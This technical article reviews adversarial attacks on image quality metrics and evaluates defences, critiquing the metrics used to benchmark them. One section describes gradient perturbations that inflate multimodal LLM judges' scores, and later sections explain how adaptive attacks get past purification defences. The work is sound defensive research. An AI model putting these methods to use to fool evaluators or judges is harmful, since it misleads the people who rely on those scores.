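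Attackers don't always need gradients, and an old formula can be much easier to fool than a neural network if they have only photo-editing software. Singh and colleagues also increased the raw photographs' saturation, sharpness and local contrast with ordinary filters. UCIQE, a widely used hand-written formula for underwater image quality, scored the result above the best enhancement in 60% to 95% of scenes, depending on the dataset. In a study with 20 viewers and 32 photographs, a milder version of this edit applied 20 times got 1% of the votes against the raw photograph, but UCIQE scored it higher every time.

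### Are vision-language metrics safer?

Some newer metrics build on models trained with both images and text. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to compare an image with short descriptions of good and bad pictures. LIQE also uses how well an image matches descriptions. Q-Align starts with a large multimodal model, which accepts images and text and produces text. It fine-tunes the model to rate a picture with one of five words from "bad" to "excellent".

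Q-Align was fairly resistant to ordinary editing. It scored the saturated and sharpened photographs above the best enhancement in only 8% of scenes in each dataset. Its worst-case agreement with people was the highest of the 73 metrics in the underwater study, although its Cohen's kappa there was just 0.23 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Resistance to simple edits is weak evidence of resistance to computed attacks. LIQE was one of eight metrics for which no simple edit outscored the best enhancement in more than half of any dataset's scenes, yet ten gradient steps fooled it in every scene. CLIP-IQA resisted iterative attacks best in 2024, but that result is weak evidence too, because a variant, CLIP-IQA+, also failed in every scene.

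LIQE may be harder to manipulate with attacks from a substitute model. In the 2025 tests of SEGA, the transfer attack by Liu and colleagues, LIQE kept its original ranking better than the other three targets, though only narrowly on one of the two datasets. This may be because LIQE had less in common with the three substitutes, which were all conventional networks. In the underwater study, the attack on RALI still raised LIQE's rate from 9% to 45%.

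Singh and colleagues did not run a gradient attack on Q-Align. Its design gives an attacker an obvious target, though. If *p*ₖ is the probability that the model assigns to the word for level *k*, the score is

$$Q=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p_k$$

The probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so someone with the model's weights can compute the gradient of *Q* as for any other metric.

Attacks on multimodal models used as judges provide indirect evidence that this would work. Wang, Pang and colleagues attacked two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (June 2026). They call one of the tasks "image quality", but the judges mostly rated how well a generated image matched its text prompt. In one method, VQAScore, the score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. In the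 other task, the judges rated how safe an image's content was, and neither task's score is a prediction of MOS.

The attack turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions and changes the pixels to make "Yes" more likely. It also pushes the model's internal activations towards the average for high-scoring images. With 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, it raised the average VQAScore on 750 images from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100 with LLaVA-1.5, and from 75.4 to 89.0 with Qwen2.5-VL. The effect was less even on judges that write out a number. The average on VIEScore, one such test, rose from 82.0 to 93.2 with Qwen2.5-VL but only from 89.2 to 89.9 with LLaVA-1.5.

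Blurring the images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's three written ratings by 7 to 12 points, so they depended partly on picture quality, but LLaVA-1.5's ratings changed by less than one point. The attack results still don't measure Q-Align's robustness, because a model can be easier to push towards "Yes, this shows a red bicycle" than towards "excellent". They do show that size and language training don't prevent gradient attacks.

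The perturbations also worked on larger models from the same family. Those computed on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL raised the 32-billion-parameter version's VQAScore from 79.2 to 90.6. On GPT-5, a commercial model with private weights, the three written ratings rose by only 0.02 to 0.70 points. These gains are too small to show that the attack transferred, because random noise alone had moved Qwen2.5-VL's written ratings by up to 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the GPT-5 result as successful deception.

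## How is a defence tested, and how can a test mislead?

A defence for a quality metric has to cancel the effect of an attack and still score unattacked images accurately. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a metric with no defence keeps its accuracy on unattacked images, and an attack cannot change the score of a metric that returns 50 for every image. Researchers therefore report several measures side by side, though each of them can make a poor defence look good.

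The measures below come mainly from *Guardians of Image Quality*, the benchmark in which Gushchin and colleagues compared defences for no-reference metrics. They released a first version in August 2024 and presented a larger one at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025.

### Two ways to measure what is left of an attack

Write *f* for the metric, *P* for the defence, *x* for an original image and *x′* for the attacked one. The August 2024 version defines two gaps, averaged over *n* images:

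$$\text{score gap}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f(P(x'_i))-f(x_i)|}{\text{range}}$$

$$\text{defended score gap}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f(P(x'_i))-f(P(x_i))|}{\text{range}}$$

The first compares the defended attacked image with the original's ordinary score. The second compares it with the score of the original after that has also passed through the defence. Take an invented image on a scale from 0 to 100:

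| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 50 | 57 |
| Attacked image | 85 | 58 |

Without the defence, the attack raises the image's score by 35 points. With the defence, the attacked image scores 58, which gives a score gap of 8% and a defended score gap of 1%. The other 7 points come from the defence itself, which raises the score of an unattacked image too.

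Which gap matters depends on how people use the defence. If a website applies it to every image, an unaltered image scores 57 and an attacked one scores 58, so the attack gains one point. If the website applies it only to images that a detector flags as suspicious, the unaltered image keeps its original score of 50 and the attack gains 8 points. Anyone who compares the new scores with ones published before the defence existed will see a 7-point rise that comes from the defence rather than from better images.

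The score gap can also mislead. Suppose a defence lowers every score by 20 points and the attack still adds 20. An original that scored 50 without the defence now scores 30, and its attacked copy scores 50. The gap between the original's undefended score and the attacked copy's defended score is zero, although every attacked image still scores 20 points higher than an unattacked image of equal quality.

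Mixing the two gaps makes defences hard to compare. In the August 2024 version of their paper, Gushchin and colleagues report the score gap in the main table for purification (processing the image before scoring it), but the defended gap in the table for certified defences. They conclude that certified methods generally have better gaps than purification methods, but those two columns can't support the comparison.

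The percentages also depend on how the range of scores is measured. Gushchin and colleagues define it as the largest difference between the scores of any two possible images, which would make a gap above 100% impossible. But their 2024 results include an average gap of 110%, for a sharpening filter under adaptive attack, so they must have calculated the range from a limited set of images. MSU's related benchmark of undefended metrics uses the difference between the highest and lowest scores on NIPS 2017, a set of images made for a competition on adversarial attacks. If ordinary photographs score only between 30 and 80 on a 100-point scale, a gap of 8 points is 8% of the full scale but 16% of the range those photographs cover.

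### When a steady score means nothing

A metric that returns the same score for every image has a defended score gap of zero. Its ordinary score gap is larger, but perhaps not large enough to raise suspicion. If the original scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a sixth of the range, a metric that always returns the average has a score gap of about 13%. Eleven of the seventeen purification methods in the August 2024 table had a larger gap, even against attacks that weren't designed to counter them.

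A defence can also squeeze the scores together, perhaps by blurring every photograph until they all look mediocre. Suppose each score ends up a tenth as far from 50 as it was. The attacked image that scored 85 now scores 53.5, its original still scores 50, and both gaps for this image fall from 35% to 3.5%. But all the other scores have moved towards 50 too, so the attacked image still overtakes the same images as before. Dividing by the range of the *defended* scores would reveal this, but the published formulas divide by the range of the undefended metric.

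Correlation with human scores shows whether a defence has made the metric's scores constant or only squeezed them into a narrower range. The clean correlation is the defended metric's rank correlation with human scores on unaltered images, and the attacked correlation is the same measure on attacked images. A constant score has no rank correlation because every image is tied. Squeezing the scores leaves the attacked correlation as low as it was with no defence.

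### One cheat among many honest images

The attacked correlation, like any rank correlation, doesn't change when an attack adds 30 points to every image's score. In a real competition, only the entrant who cheats gains the 30 points, which may be enough to move them from last place to first.

Nor would attacking a single image in the test solve the problem. If a perfect metric ranks *n* images and an attack moves the worst one to the top, every other image drops one place, and the correlation becomes

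$$\text{SROCC}=1-\frac{6}{n+1}$$

If an attack moves one image from last place to first among ten, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.45. Among 1,000 images it is 0.994, so the correlation hardly changes even though the attacked image now ranks first. A more direct test would attack one image at a time, pass every image through the defence and count how many unattacked images the attacked one overtakes. If the attack still raises the image's score by one point after the defence, the image gains no places when scores are five points apart, but about ten when they are 0.1 points apart.

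*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* also uses the root-mean-square error between the predicted scores and MOS. This error can detect a uniform rise in scores. If a metric's scores start out accurate, an attack that adds 30 points to all of them increases the error.

A defended metric could have a high clean correlation and yet miss small flaws. To test for this, researchers could save one photograph at several slightly different compression levels and check whether the defended metric still ranks the copies in the right order.

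Small samples can also make a test misleading. Certified defences need so many runs of the metric that Gushchin and colleagues tested them on only ten images in 2024. For a single metric and attack, a correlation of 0.76 measured on ten images could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. With 1,000 images, the range would be roughly 0.73 to 0.79. Averaging over several metrics and attacks reduces some of the noise, but it can't correct for an unusual set of images, because every metric is tested on the same ten.

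### Does the defended image still look like the original?

A purification method changes the picture, so the benchmark also measures image fidelity. For each attacked image, it compares the purified version with the original:

$$\text{fidelity}=\text{SSIM}(P(x'),x)+\frac{\text{PSNR}(P(x'),x)}{40}$$

For example, an SSIM of 0.95 and a PSNR of 34 dB give 0.95 + 34/40 = 1.80. Dividing PSNR by 40 brings the two terms to a similar size, but it also makes 4 dB of PSNR count as much as 0.1 of SSIM, an equivalence with no obvious basis in what people see.

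SSIM and PSNR both compare pixels at the same position, so they fail when a defence moves the picture. If the left half of an image is black and the right half is white, mirroring it changes every pixel value by 255 and PSNR falls to 0 dB, the lowest possible value, although the picture is just as sharp and clean. In the August 2024 results, average fidelity was 0.55 for mirroring, 0.61 for rotation and 0.65 for cropping, compared with 1.15 to 1.77 for the other purification methods. Gushchin and colleagues warn that the measure doesn't reflect visual differences for these three methods.

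The attacked images with no defence have the highest fidelity in that table, 1.93. Attackers keep their changes small, so an attacked image is already close to its original, and almost anything a defence does moves it further away. Fidelity therefore measures how little a defence changes the image, not whether it removes the attack. It matters most when people will look at the purified image. If the defence only prepares a temporary copy for the metric, nobody sees whether the photograph has been mirrored, and the effect on the score matters instead.

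### Attacks designed to beat the defence

The easiest test to run uses images that someone has already attacked. Researchers compute the perturbations on the undefended metric, pass the attacked images through the defence and score them. Gushchin and colleagues made a set of more than 215,000 attacked images for this purpose in 2024. This test measures how a defence performs against attackers who don't know it is there.

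An adaptive attacker does know, and searches for the image with the highest score after the defence, *f*(*P*(*x′*)). If the defence is differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(P(x))=J_P(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f(P(x))$$

*J*ₚ is a matrix that gives the effect of each input pixel value on each output value. The attacker doesn't have to write it out, because neural network training software can treat the defence as another layer and compute the product automatically.

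Suppose a defence halves the width and height of an image by replacing each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average. An ordinary attack might change the four values in a block by +2, −2, +2 and −2. These changes average to zero, so the defence removes the perturbation completely. But an adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the defence, which is the same for all four values, and therefore changes each of them by +2. This attack uses the same budget but raises the average by 2, so the defence gives no protection in that block.

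#### Defences with no useful gradient

Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers that describe the pattern in each small block. If the rounding step is 10, then 23 and 24 both become 20. A tiny change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls, even though raising the value to 26 would change the output to 30. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used the term "gradient masking" for this kind of false protection in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). The weakness is still there, and an attacker can find it with a substitute model.

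Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a more direct way around the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker runs the real defence to get the score, but uses a differentiable approximation of it to compute the gradient. If the defence's output closely resembles its input, the attacker can approximate it by assuming that the two are equal. In the rounding example, the attacker assumes that going from 23 to 24 raises the output by 1, and so keeps raising the value until it passes 25 and the output jumps.

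"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at the same 2018 conference, and found that seven depended on masked or otherwise unhelpful gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The technique also works on quality metrics, because it needs only a score to increase and an approximate direction in which to change the image.

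#### Random defences

A defence that crops an image at a random position, or adds random noise, gives a different gradient on every run. A perturbation that suits one crop may do nothing for the next. The remedy is to average the gradients over many runs:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x f(P_{r_j}(x))$$

Here *r*ⱼ stands for the random choices in run *j*. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the score at a rate of 3 for half of the possible crops and lowers it at a rate of 1 for the other half. A single run gives the wrong direction half the time, but the average rate is +1, so the attacker should raise the value. This averaging method, called expectation over transformation, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues.

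Averaging over 20 runs multiplies the computation in every step by 20, which gives researchers a reason to skip the averaging. The August 2024 benchmark already took about 5,000 hours of graphics-card time.

Random defences also let people raise an image's score without altering the image, which a test that scores each image only once can't detect. If an unaltered image's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, someone who submits it 20 times and keeps the best result will gain about 5.6 points on average.

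#### Signs that an attack was too weak

An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences for classifiers, though the researchers who proposed them had generally tried adaptive attacks of their own. Each defence needed an attack built around its particular weak point.

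Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list some checks for whether an attack is working properly. An attack with many small steps should beat one with a single large step, and a larger perturbation budget should never give a weaker result. An attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one who can only query the model. If any of these checks fails, the attack has probably got stuck, and its failure to break the defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

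### How Gushchin and colleagues built their benchmark

The benchmark grew between its two versions. The 2024 column is based on the first version, and the 2025 column combines information from the ICML abstract and the project page.

| | August 2024 | ICML 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purification methods | 17 | 17 |
| Training methods | 2 | 7 |
| Certified methods | 6 | 6 |
| All defences | 25 | 30 |
| Attacks | 14 | 14 |
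| No-reference metrics | 7 | 9 |
| Image datasets | KonIQ-10k | KonIQ-10k, KADID-10k, NIPS 2017, AGIQA-3K |

The two extra metrics are CLIP-IQA+ and TOPIQ. The new datasets extend the tests beyond ordinary photographs to artificially distorted pictures (KADID-10k) and AI-generated ones (AGIQA-3K).

In 2024, Gushchin and colleagues sorted KonIQ-10k photographs into ten groups by detail, colourfulness and mean opinion score (MOS), then drew 100 at random from each. This gives a varied test set, but KonCept was trained on about 70% of KonIQ-10k. Unless the researchers excluded those training images, the test set probably includes many of them, which would inflate KonCept's correlation with human scores on unattacked images. Using four datasets reduces this risk.

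They ran each attack at three strengths and each adjustable purification method at up to five. For every method, the main results use the setting with the highest correlation under attack. This overstates how well the adjustable methods work, because the setting is chosen using the same attacked images as the final figure. The project's online leaderboard uses the same rule. MSU (2024) released an alpha version of it on 30 June 2024, with a table for purification under non-adaptive attacks. Anyone who picks a defence from that table is preparing for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

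For the adaptive tests in the 2024 version, Gushchin and colleagues placed each differentiable defence in front of the metric and gave the attacks the gradients of both. They report no adaptive results for two purification methods, JPEG and colour quantisation (reducing the number of colours). Both methods round values, which would stall a plain gradient attack, so the missing results aren't evidence of robustness. The benchmark does include an adaptive test of DiffJPEG, a differentiable imitation of JPEG. The natural next test would be to compute perturbations on DiffJPEG and try them on real JPEG files, but Gushchin and colleagues say they had not yet evaluated transfer between defences.

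The paper suggests that random defences such as rotation and cropping held up better because attacks are harder to adapt to them. That may be true, but the main text doesn't mention averaging gradients over the random choices, so part of the advantage could come from attackers following noisy gradients.

Comparing the two columns in the August 2024 table may also exaggerate how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. An attacker who knows that the defence mirrors every image can attack the mirrored copy and then mirror it back, so the metric should be about as vulnerable as it is with no defence. But the average score gap is 60% for undefended metrics and 88% for mirroring under adaptive attack. Mirroring slightly changes the scores of unattacked images too, but hardly by enough to explain a 28-point difference. The adaptive runs probably differed in some other way, such as the strength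 of the attacks.

Averages over all 14 attacks can hide a weakness to one of them, with or without a defence. A defence that leaves a gap of 2% under thirteen attacks and 60% under the fourteenth averages about 6%, which looks better than one that leaves a gap of 8% under every attack. The averages in the August 2024 version hide a lot of such variation. The average gap of 60% for undefended metrics has a spread of plus or minus 57 points, which Gushchin and colleagues attribute to differences between metrics, attacks and attack strengths.

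Testing at a single perturbation budget can mislead in the same way, since one defence may do best against faint perturbations and another against strong ones. *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes an Integral Robustness Score, which covers several perturbation sizes. This is more informative than a test at 2/255 alone, but two defences with opposite strengths can still get the same score.

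### What the human votes can settle

The 2025 project page lists a human study with more than 60,000 votes among the benchmark's main features, but it doesn't state what the viewers judged. If they judged whether a purified photograph looks as good as its original, their votes could be used to check the fidelity score, including for mirrored and cropped images. If they compared attacked images with their originals, the votes would show whether the old MOS still applied after the attack. Without knowing which comparison they made, readers can't use the vote total as evidence that a particular defence works.

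Research on image classifiers shows why human judges are needed to answer the second question. Fazlija (2025) had 346 participants examine images from six unrestricted attacks, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise). None of the six produced changes that people reliably missed. If the same holds for colour attacks on quality metrics, the original scores are no longer right for some attacked images, yet a defence still does better on both gap measures by restoring those scores. Fazlija also tested GPT-4o, a commercial model that accepts images, in place of the human judges, but it consistently detected the altered images for only four of the six attacks.

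## Does cleaning the image before scoring it work?

Purification, which processes an image before the metric scores it, needs no retraining and works with any metric. The simplest versions take less than a millisecond. In the 2024 benchmark, purification often worked well against attackers who didn't know about it, but much less well against those who did.

Gushchin and colleagues define the ideal purifier *P* as one that turns an attacked image *x′* into

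$$P(x')=\arg\min_{x''}\;|f(x'')-f(x)|+\lambda\,\rho(x'',x)$$

This is the image *x″* that comes closest to the original *x* in both score and appearance. ρ measures the distance between two images, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Nobody can compute *x″* in practice, because both terms need the original. Real methods rely on a guess about what perturbations look like, usually that they are faint and fine-grained, but film grain and light compression damage look like that too.

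Cleaning an image before scoring it can inflate the score even when nobody has attacked the image. Suppose a photograph taken in poor light is grainy, with an MOS of 35 and a similar score from the metric. If a denoiser smooths away the grain and the metric then gives the result 60, the score is 25 points too high for the original photograph.

### What each method removes

JPEG compression divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns. Rounding erases many small changes, but it can also magnify a change that crosses a rounding boundary. If the step is 20 and an attack raises a pattern's strength from 9 to 11, the rounded value jumps from 0 to 20. The method works because the fine patterns in photographs are mostly weak, so small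 changes rarely cross a boundary. Faint grain disappears for the same reason, and strong compression adds visible blocks. Colour quantisation can also erase small changes, but it may turn a smooth sky into bands.

**Geometric changes.** An attacker usually tunes a perturbation to the exact position of every pixel. Mirroring, rotating, cropping or resizing the image breaks that alignment. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* cites an earlier experiment in which cropping and resizing worked against universal perturbations. Mirroring keeps every flaw in the picture, so it reduces accuracy by almost nothing. Cropping may remove a flaw, such as a blurred corner, that made people rate the photograph lower. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which hides grain and can make a slightly blurred photograph look as sharp as an unblurred one.

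**Blurring.** A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it. As in the earlier example of averaging 2 × 2 blocks, finely alternating changes cancel out, while changes that are uniform across a wide area remain. A median filter uses the middle value of the neighbourhood instead, and a bilateral filter preserves edges by averaging only neighbours of similar brightness. All three can remove real detail. Sharpness is one of the main things a quality metric has to measure, and heavy blurring hides which photographs were in focus.

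**Denoising and restoration.** Some networks repair images by replacing damage with plausible detail. MPRNet removes noise, blur and rain in three stages. Real-ESRGAN enlarges images but can also restore them at their original size. DISCO, a defence built to resist attacks, predicts a clean colour for each pixel from the features around it. In the 2024 purification study's viewing test, people preferred the images from Real-ESRGAN, MPRNet and diffusion-based methods. A very good repair is useful if people will look at the cleaned picture, but it is a problem if the score is supposed to describe the picture before cleaning, because the metric then scores the repaired version.

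### Diffusion purification, step by step

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. It cleans an image in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the attacked image.
2. Stop while the main content is still recognisable but the noise is much larger than the perturbation.
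3. Run the generator in reverse, removing a little of the noise at a time until a clean image is left.

After the first two steps, the image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise and *a*ₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Take *a*ₜ = 0.96, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. The image keeps 98% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. On this scale an attack of 4/255 changes each value by about 0.03, so the noise is more than six times as large.

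The noise helps partly by moving the image to a point where the metric's gradients are different, so the perturbation no longer fits them as well. It doesn't cancel the perturbation, and if the metric responded linearly, random noise would barely change the score and would leave the attacker's gain in place. The rest of the benefit comes from the reverse process, in which the generator uses what it learned from its training images to redraw the fine detail that the noise has hidden.

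The generator cannot distinguish faint details added by an attacker from those produced by a cheap camera, so it may remove grain from a poor photograph and raise its score. The 2024 purification study also found that DiffPure blurs images, which lowers the scores of sharp ones. Adding more noise removes stronger perturbations, but the generator then replaces more of the original picture with new detail.

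### Results with and without knowledge of the defence

The figures below are from the August 2024 version of the benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, averaged over seven metrics and 14 attacks. Averages in the larger ICML version of July 2025 may differ. The table gives the rank correlation between metric scores and human scores on unaltered images, on images attacked without knowledge of the defence, and on images from adaptive attacks, which target the defence and the metric together.

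| Defence | Clean correlation | Attacked, defence unknown | Attacked, adaptive | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.453 ± 0.19 | – | 0 |
| Mirroring | 0.768 | 0.710 ± 0.07 | 0.356 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Sharpening | 0.741 | 0.416 ± 0.23 | 0.267 ± 0.21 | 1.6 |
| JPEG | 0.735 | 0.718 ± 0.04 | not tested | 328 |
| Colour quantisation | 0.732 | 0.645 ± 0.13 | not tested | 0.08 |
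| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 0.703 ± 0.04 | 0.651 ± 0.11 | 27 |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 0.693 ± 0.05 | 0.567 ± 0.17 | 32 |
| Cropping | 0.706 | 0.575 ± 0.11 | 0.441 ± 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 0.703 | 0.576 ± 0.12 | 0.552 ± 0.10 | 5.6 |
| Recolouring filter (FCN) | 0.699 | 0.537 ± 0.15 | 0.177 ± 0.24 | 0.5 |
| DISCO | 0.688 | 0.677 ± 0.03 | 0.505 ± 0.11 | 72 |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 0.598 ± 0.08 | 0.241 ± 0.17 | 0.4 |
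| Rotation | 0.667 | 0.582 ± 0.07 | 0.502 ± 0.15 | 4.8 |
| MPRNet | 0.646 | 0.562 ± 0.08 | 0.517 ± 0.11 | 89 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 0.642 | 0.396 ± 0.20 | 0.261 ± 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Median blur | 0.637 | 0.424 ± 0.18 | 0.416 ± 0.16 | 0.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 0.347 ± 0.20 | 0.278 ± 0.18 | 1.5 |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 0.549 ± 0.05 | 0.466 ± 0.07 | 2,627 |

Some defences that need little computation work well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. JPEG, mirroring and differentiable JPEG recover most of the correlation lost to the attacks and reduce the average score gap (the distance from the original score, as a share of the metric's range) from 60% to between 10% and 12%. Under attack, metrics defended with Gaussian blur have a lower correlation than undefended ones. Gushchin and colleagues call it counterintuitive that filtering out fine detail doesn't stop the attacks.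 Much of the explanation may be that blurring makes the metric much less accurate even without an attack.

For adaptive attacks, mirroring is probably a better baseline than the undefended figure of 0.453. It gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it, so its correlation of 0.356 is roughly what undefended metrics would score under the same attacks. Against that baseline, nine methods help and five (sharpening, resizing, shrinking and enlarging, Gaussian blur, and the recolouring filter) do worse than no defence. Gushchin and colleagues describe mirroring as the worst method under adaptive attack, but those five have lower correlations in their table.

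DiffPure lowers the correlation from 0.748 to 0.566 even on clean images, and adaptive attacks lower it by only another 0.10. It does limit how far these attacks move scores, with an average gap of 28%, against 88% for mirroring. But differentiable JPEG has a similar gap (32%) and much better correlations in every column, and it takes about a hundredth of the time. On these figures, differentiable JPEG is the obvious first choice among the methods tested against adaptive attacks.

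The intervals are wide, and those for differentiable JPEG (0.651 ± 0.11) and random noise (0.567 ± 0.17) overlap under adaptive attack. Comparing the two methods one attack at a time could still show a consistent difference, because both faced the same kinds of attack on the same metrics. The gap between MPRNet (0.517) and DISCO (0.505) is too small to be a reason for choosing MPRNet. Stronger attacks generally weakened the defences, but the leading methods stayed the same.

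Running times depend heavily on the software. Ordinary JPEG took 328 milliseconds in this study but about 63 milliseconds in the 2024 purification study, while Real-ESRGAN took 5.6 milliseconds in this study and about 99 milliseconds in the 2024 one. DiffPure was the slowest method in this study, at 2.6 seconds per image. The 2024 study ran it at about three images per second, which is still far too slow to clean every frame of a live video.

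### Why some adaptive results may be too good

The benchmark has not tested ordinary JPEG or colour quantisation against adaptive attacks, so their good results apply only to attackers who don't know the defence is in use. Differentiable JPEG gives a rough idea of how real JPEG would perform, but its own result may be too favourable.

A differentiable version of JPEG has to replace rounding with something that has a slope. One common choice, if *r* is the whole number nearest to *c*, is

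$$h(c)=r+(c-r)^3$$

The slope of this curve is 3(*c* − *r*)², which is 0.48 at a distance of 0.4 from a whole number but only 0.03 at a distance of 0.1. Most fine patterns in a photograph have values close to zero, where the curve is almost flat. An attack that follows these slopes would leave most of them nearly unchanged, even though a larger push could change the rounded result. An attacker can avoid this by running the real compression and treating its slope as 1. If the benchmark's version uses a similar curve, part of its 0.651 may come from weak gradients. Repeating the test with the substitute slope would be an easy way to check.

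Rotation, cropping, random noise and DiffPure may also look stronger than they are, because the benchmark's main text doesn't mention averaging gradients over their random choices. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies attacks on purification by compression, describes such averaging as a common addition to attacks on random defences. Leaving it out probably matters most for attacks with few steps, because the random choice changes at each step and many steps therefore provide some of the averaging.

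Gushchin and colleagues also credit randomness for differentiable JPEG and Real-ESRGAN holding up better, but both normally give the same output for the same image. Differentiable JPEG kept the highest correlation of all, so randomness can't fully explain why some methods held up better.

### Adding sharpness back, and undoing a change of colour

*Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* tested 16 purification methods against ten attacks in April 2024. The main results are for one metric, LinearityIQA, and the attacks weren't adaptive. The study measured the difference between the purified image's score and the original image's score, as a percentage of the original score. It also measured the rank correlation between scores on original and purified images. This isn't a correlation with human scores, so the figures aren't comparable with the benchmark's.

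Because DiffPure blurs images and metrics penalise blur, the researchers tried two additions. Sharpening the image after diffusion reduced the average error from 9.3% to 8.2% but raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.746 to 0.750, the highest in the study. Copying the edge pixels back from the attacked image raised the error to 19.5% and lowered the correlation to 0.480. The researchers suspected that LinearityIQA relies heavily on edges. Copying pixels from the attacked image also copies the perturbation, and the results for individual attacks support this explanation. The table gives the average error for some of the methods.

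| Method | No attack | Recolouring attack | FGSM family | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 4.3% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| DiffPure | 15% | 12% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| DiffPure with sharpening | 11% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| DiffPure with copied edges | 7.4% | 6.2% | 25% | 26% |
| Gaussian blur | 24% | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| Recolouring filter (FCN) | 3.8% | 4.0% | 57% | 59% |

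DiffPure and Gaussian blur have larger errors on unattacked images than on strongly attacked ones, probably because they lower every score, which cancels part of the increase from the attack. Suppose an image normally scores 50. DiffPure lowers the unattacked version's score by 15%, to 42.5, and leaves the attacked version's score 6.6% away from 50, at either 46.7 or 53.3. Despite its smaller error, the attacked version still scores about 4 or 11 points higher than the unattacked one. Sharpening helps mainly by restoring some of the score that unattacked images lose.

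The recolouring filter, called the FCN filter, is a network with just three convolutional layers. The researchers trained it to recover the originals of 160 images recoloured by an attack called AdvCF, and used another 40 to choose the best version. Against AdvCF it had the smallest error of any method, 4.0%. But AdvCF was a fairly weak attack, and mirroring did nearly as well without any training.

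The same filter left errors of 57% and 59% against attacks that add fine noise. Every damaged example in its training had the right details and the wrong colours, so it learned to correct colours and leave details alone, including any that an attacker had added. Only one of the 14 attacks in the later benchmark, cAdv, recolours images, and it isn't the attack used in the filter's original training. Adaptive attacks reduced the filter's correlation to 0.177, the lowest in that benchmark. The filter is also a small convolutional network, which passes useful gradients straight back to the attacker.

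In the April 2024 study, JPEG and resizing have identical figures to three decimal places on every measure except speed, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake. The study also concludes that rotation can defeat attacks, but rotation left errors of 31% against Korhonen and You's attack and 35% against Zhang and colleagues' attack.

The 2025 journal version of the study presents purification as useful mainly when the attacker doesn't know about it, but also as effective against adaptive attacks. The 2024 benchmark supports the claim about adaptive attacks for some methods, but not for mirroring, resizing or the recolouring filter. According to the journal version, the researchers didn't simply detect and reject attacked images because a detector may miss new or subtle attacks, and even when it catches one, it doesn't supply the correct score.

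### Combining many random versions

A defence that transforms an image once at random gives an unstable score. Averaging over many transformations makes the score steadier and forces an attacker to find a perturbation that works for most of them. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) applied this idea to LPIPS in *E-LPIPS*. Their metric applies the same random transformation *T*, such as a shift or a mirror image, to both pictures before comparing them, and averages the distances:

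$$d_E(x,x_0)=\mathbb{E}_T\big[d(T(x),T(x_0))\big]$$

Two identical images still have a distance of zero when both undergo the same transformation, because they remain identical. Unlike a denoiser, the method does not have to repair the judged image. If both images shift two pixels to the left, the noise in one of them remains, and the metric can still detect it. Transformations are therefore a more natural defence for full-reference metrics than for no-reference ones.

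Kettunen and colleagues reported in 2019 that averaging the metric over random transformations made it robust to attack while it continued to predict human judgements well. They noted that the same technique was known not to make classifiers robust. In 2024, *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* still listed E-LPIPS among the very few quality metrics presented as robust versions of existing ones. But the average also has a gradient, which an attacker can estimate from a sample of transformations. The metric is robust only if no small perturbation works well across the whole family of transformations, and tests against the 2019 attacks can't rule out that a stronger attack would find one.

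Averaging also reduces the gain from submitting the same image repeatedly. In the earlier example, the best of 20 submissions gained about 5.6 points. Averaging 25 runs for each submission would cut that gain to about 1.1 points but require 25 times as much computation.

*Secure Video Quality Assessment Resisting Adversarial Attacks* (2024) builds randomness into a video metric called SecureVQA. The metric randomly samples pieces of each frame from a grid, so an attacker can't be sure which pixels will count. It also randomises pixel values to disrupt the perturbation, and adds information about changes over time to make up for what the sampling loses. Adding this information fits the earlier finding that motion features make video metrics somewhat harder to attack.

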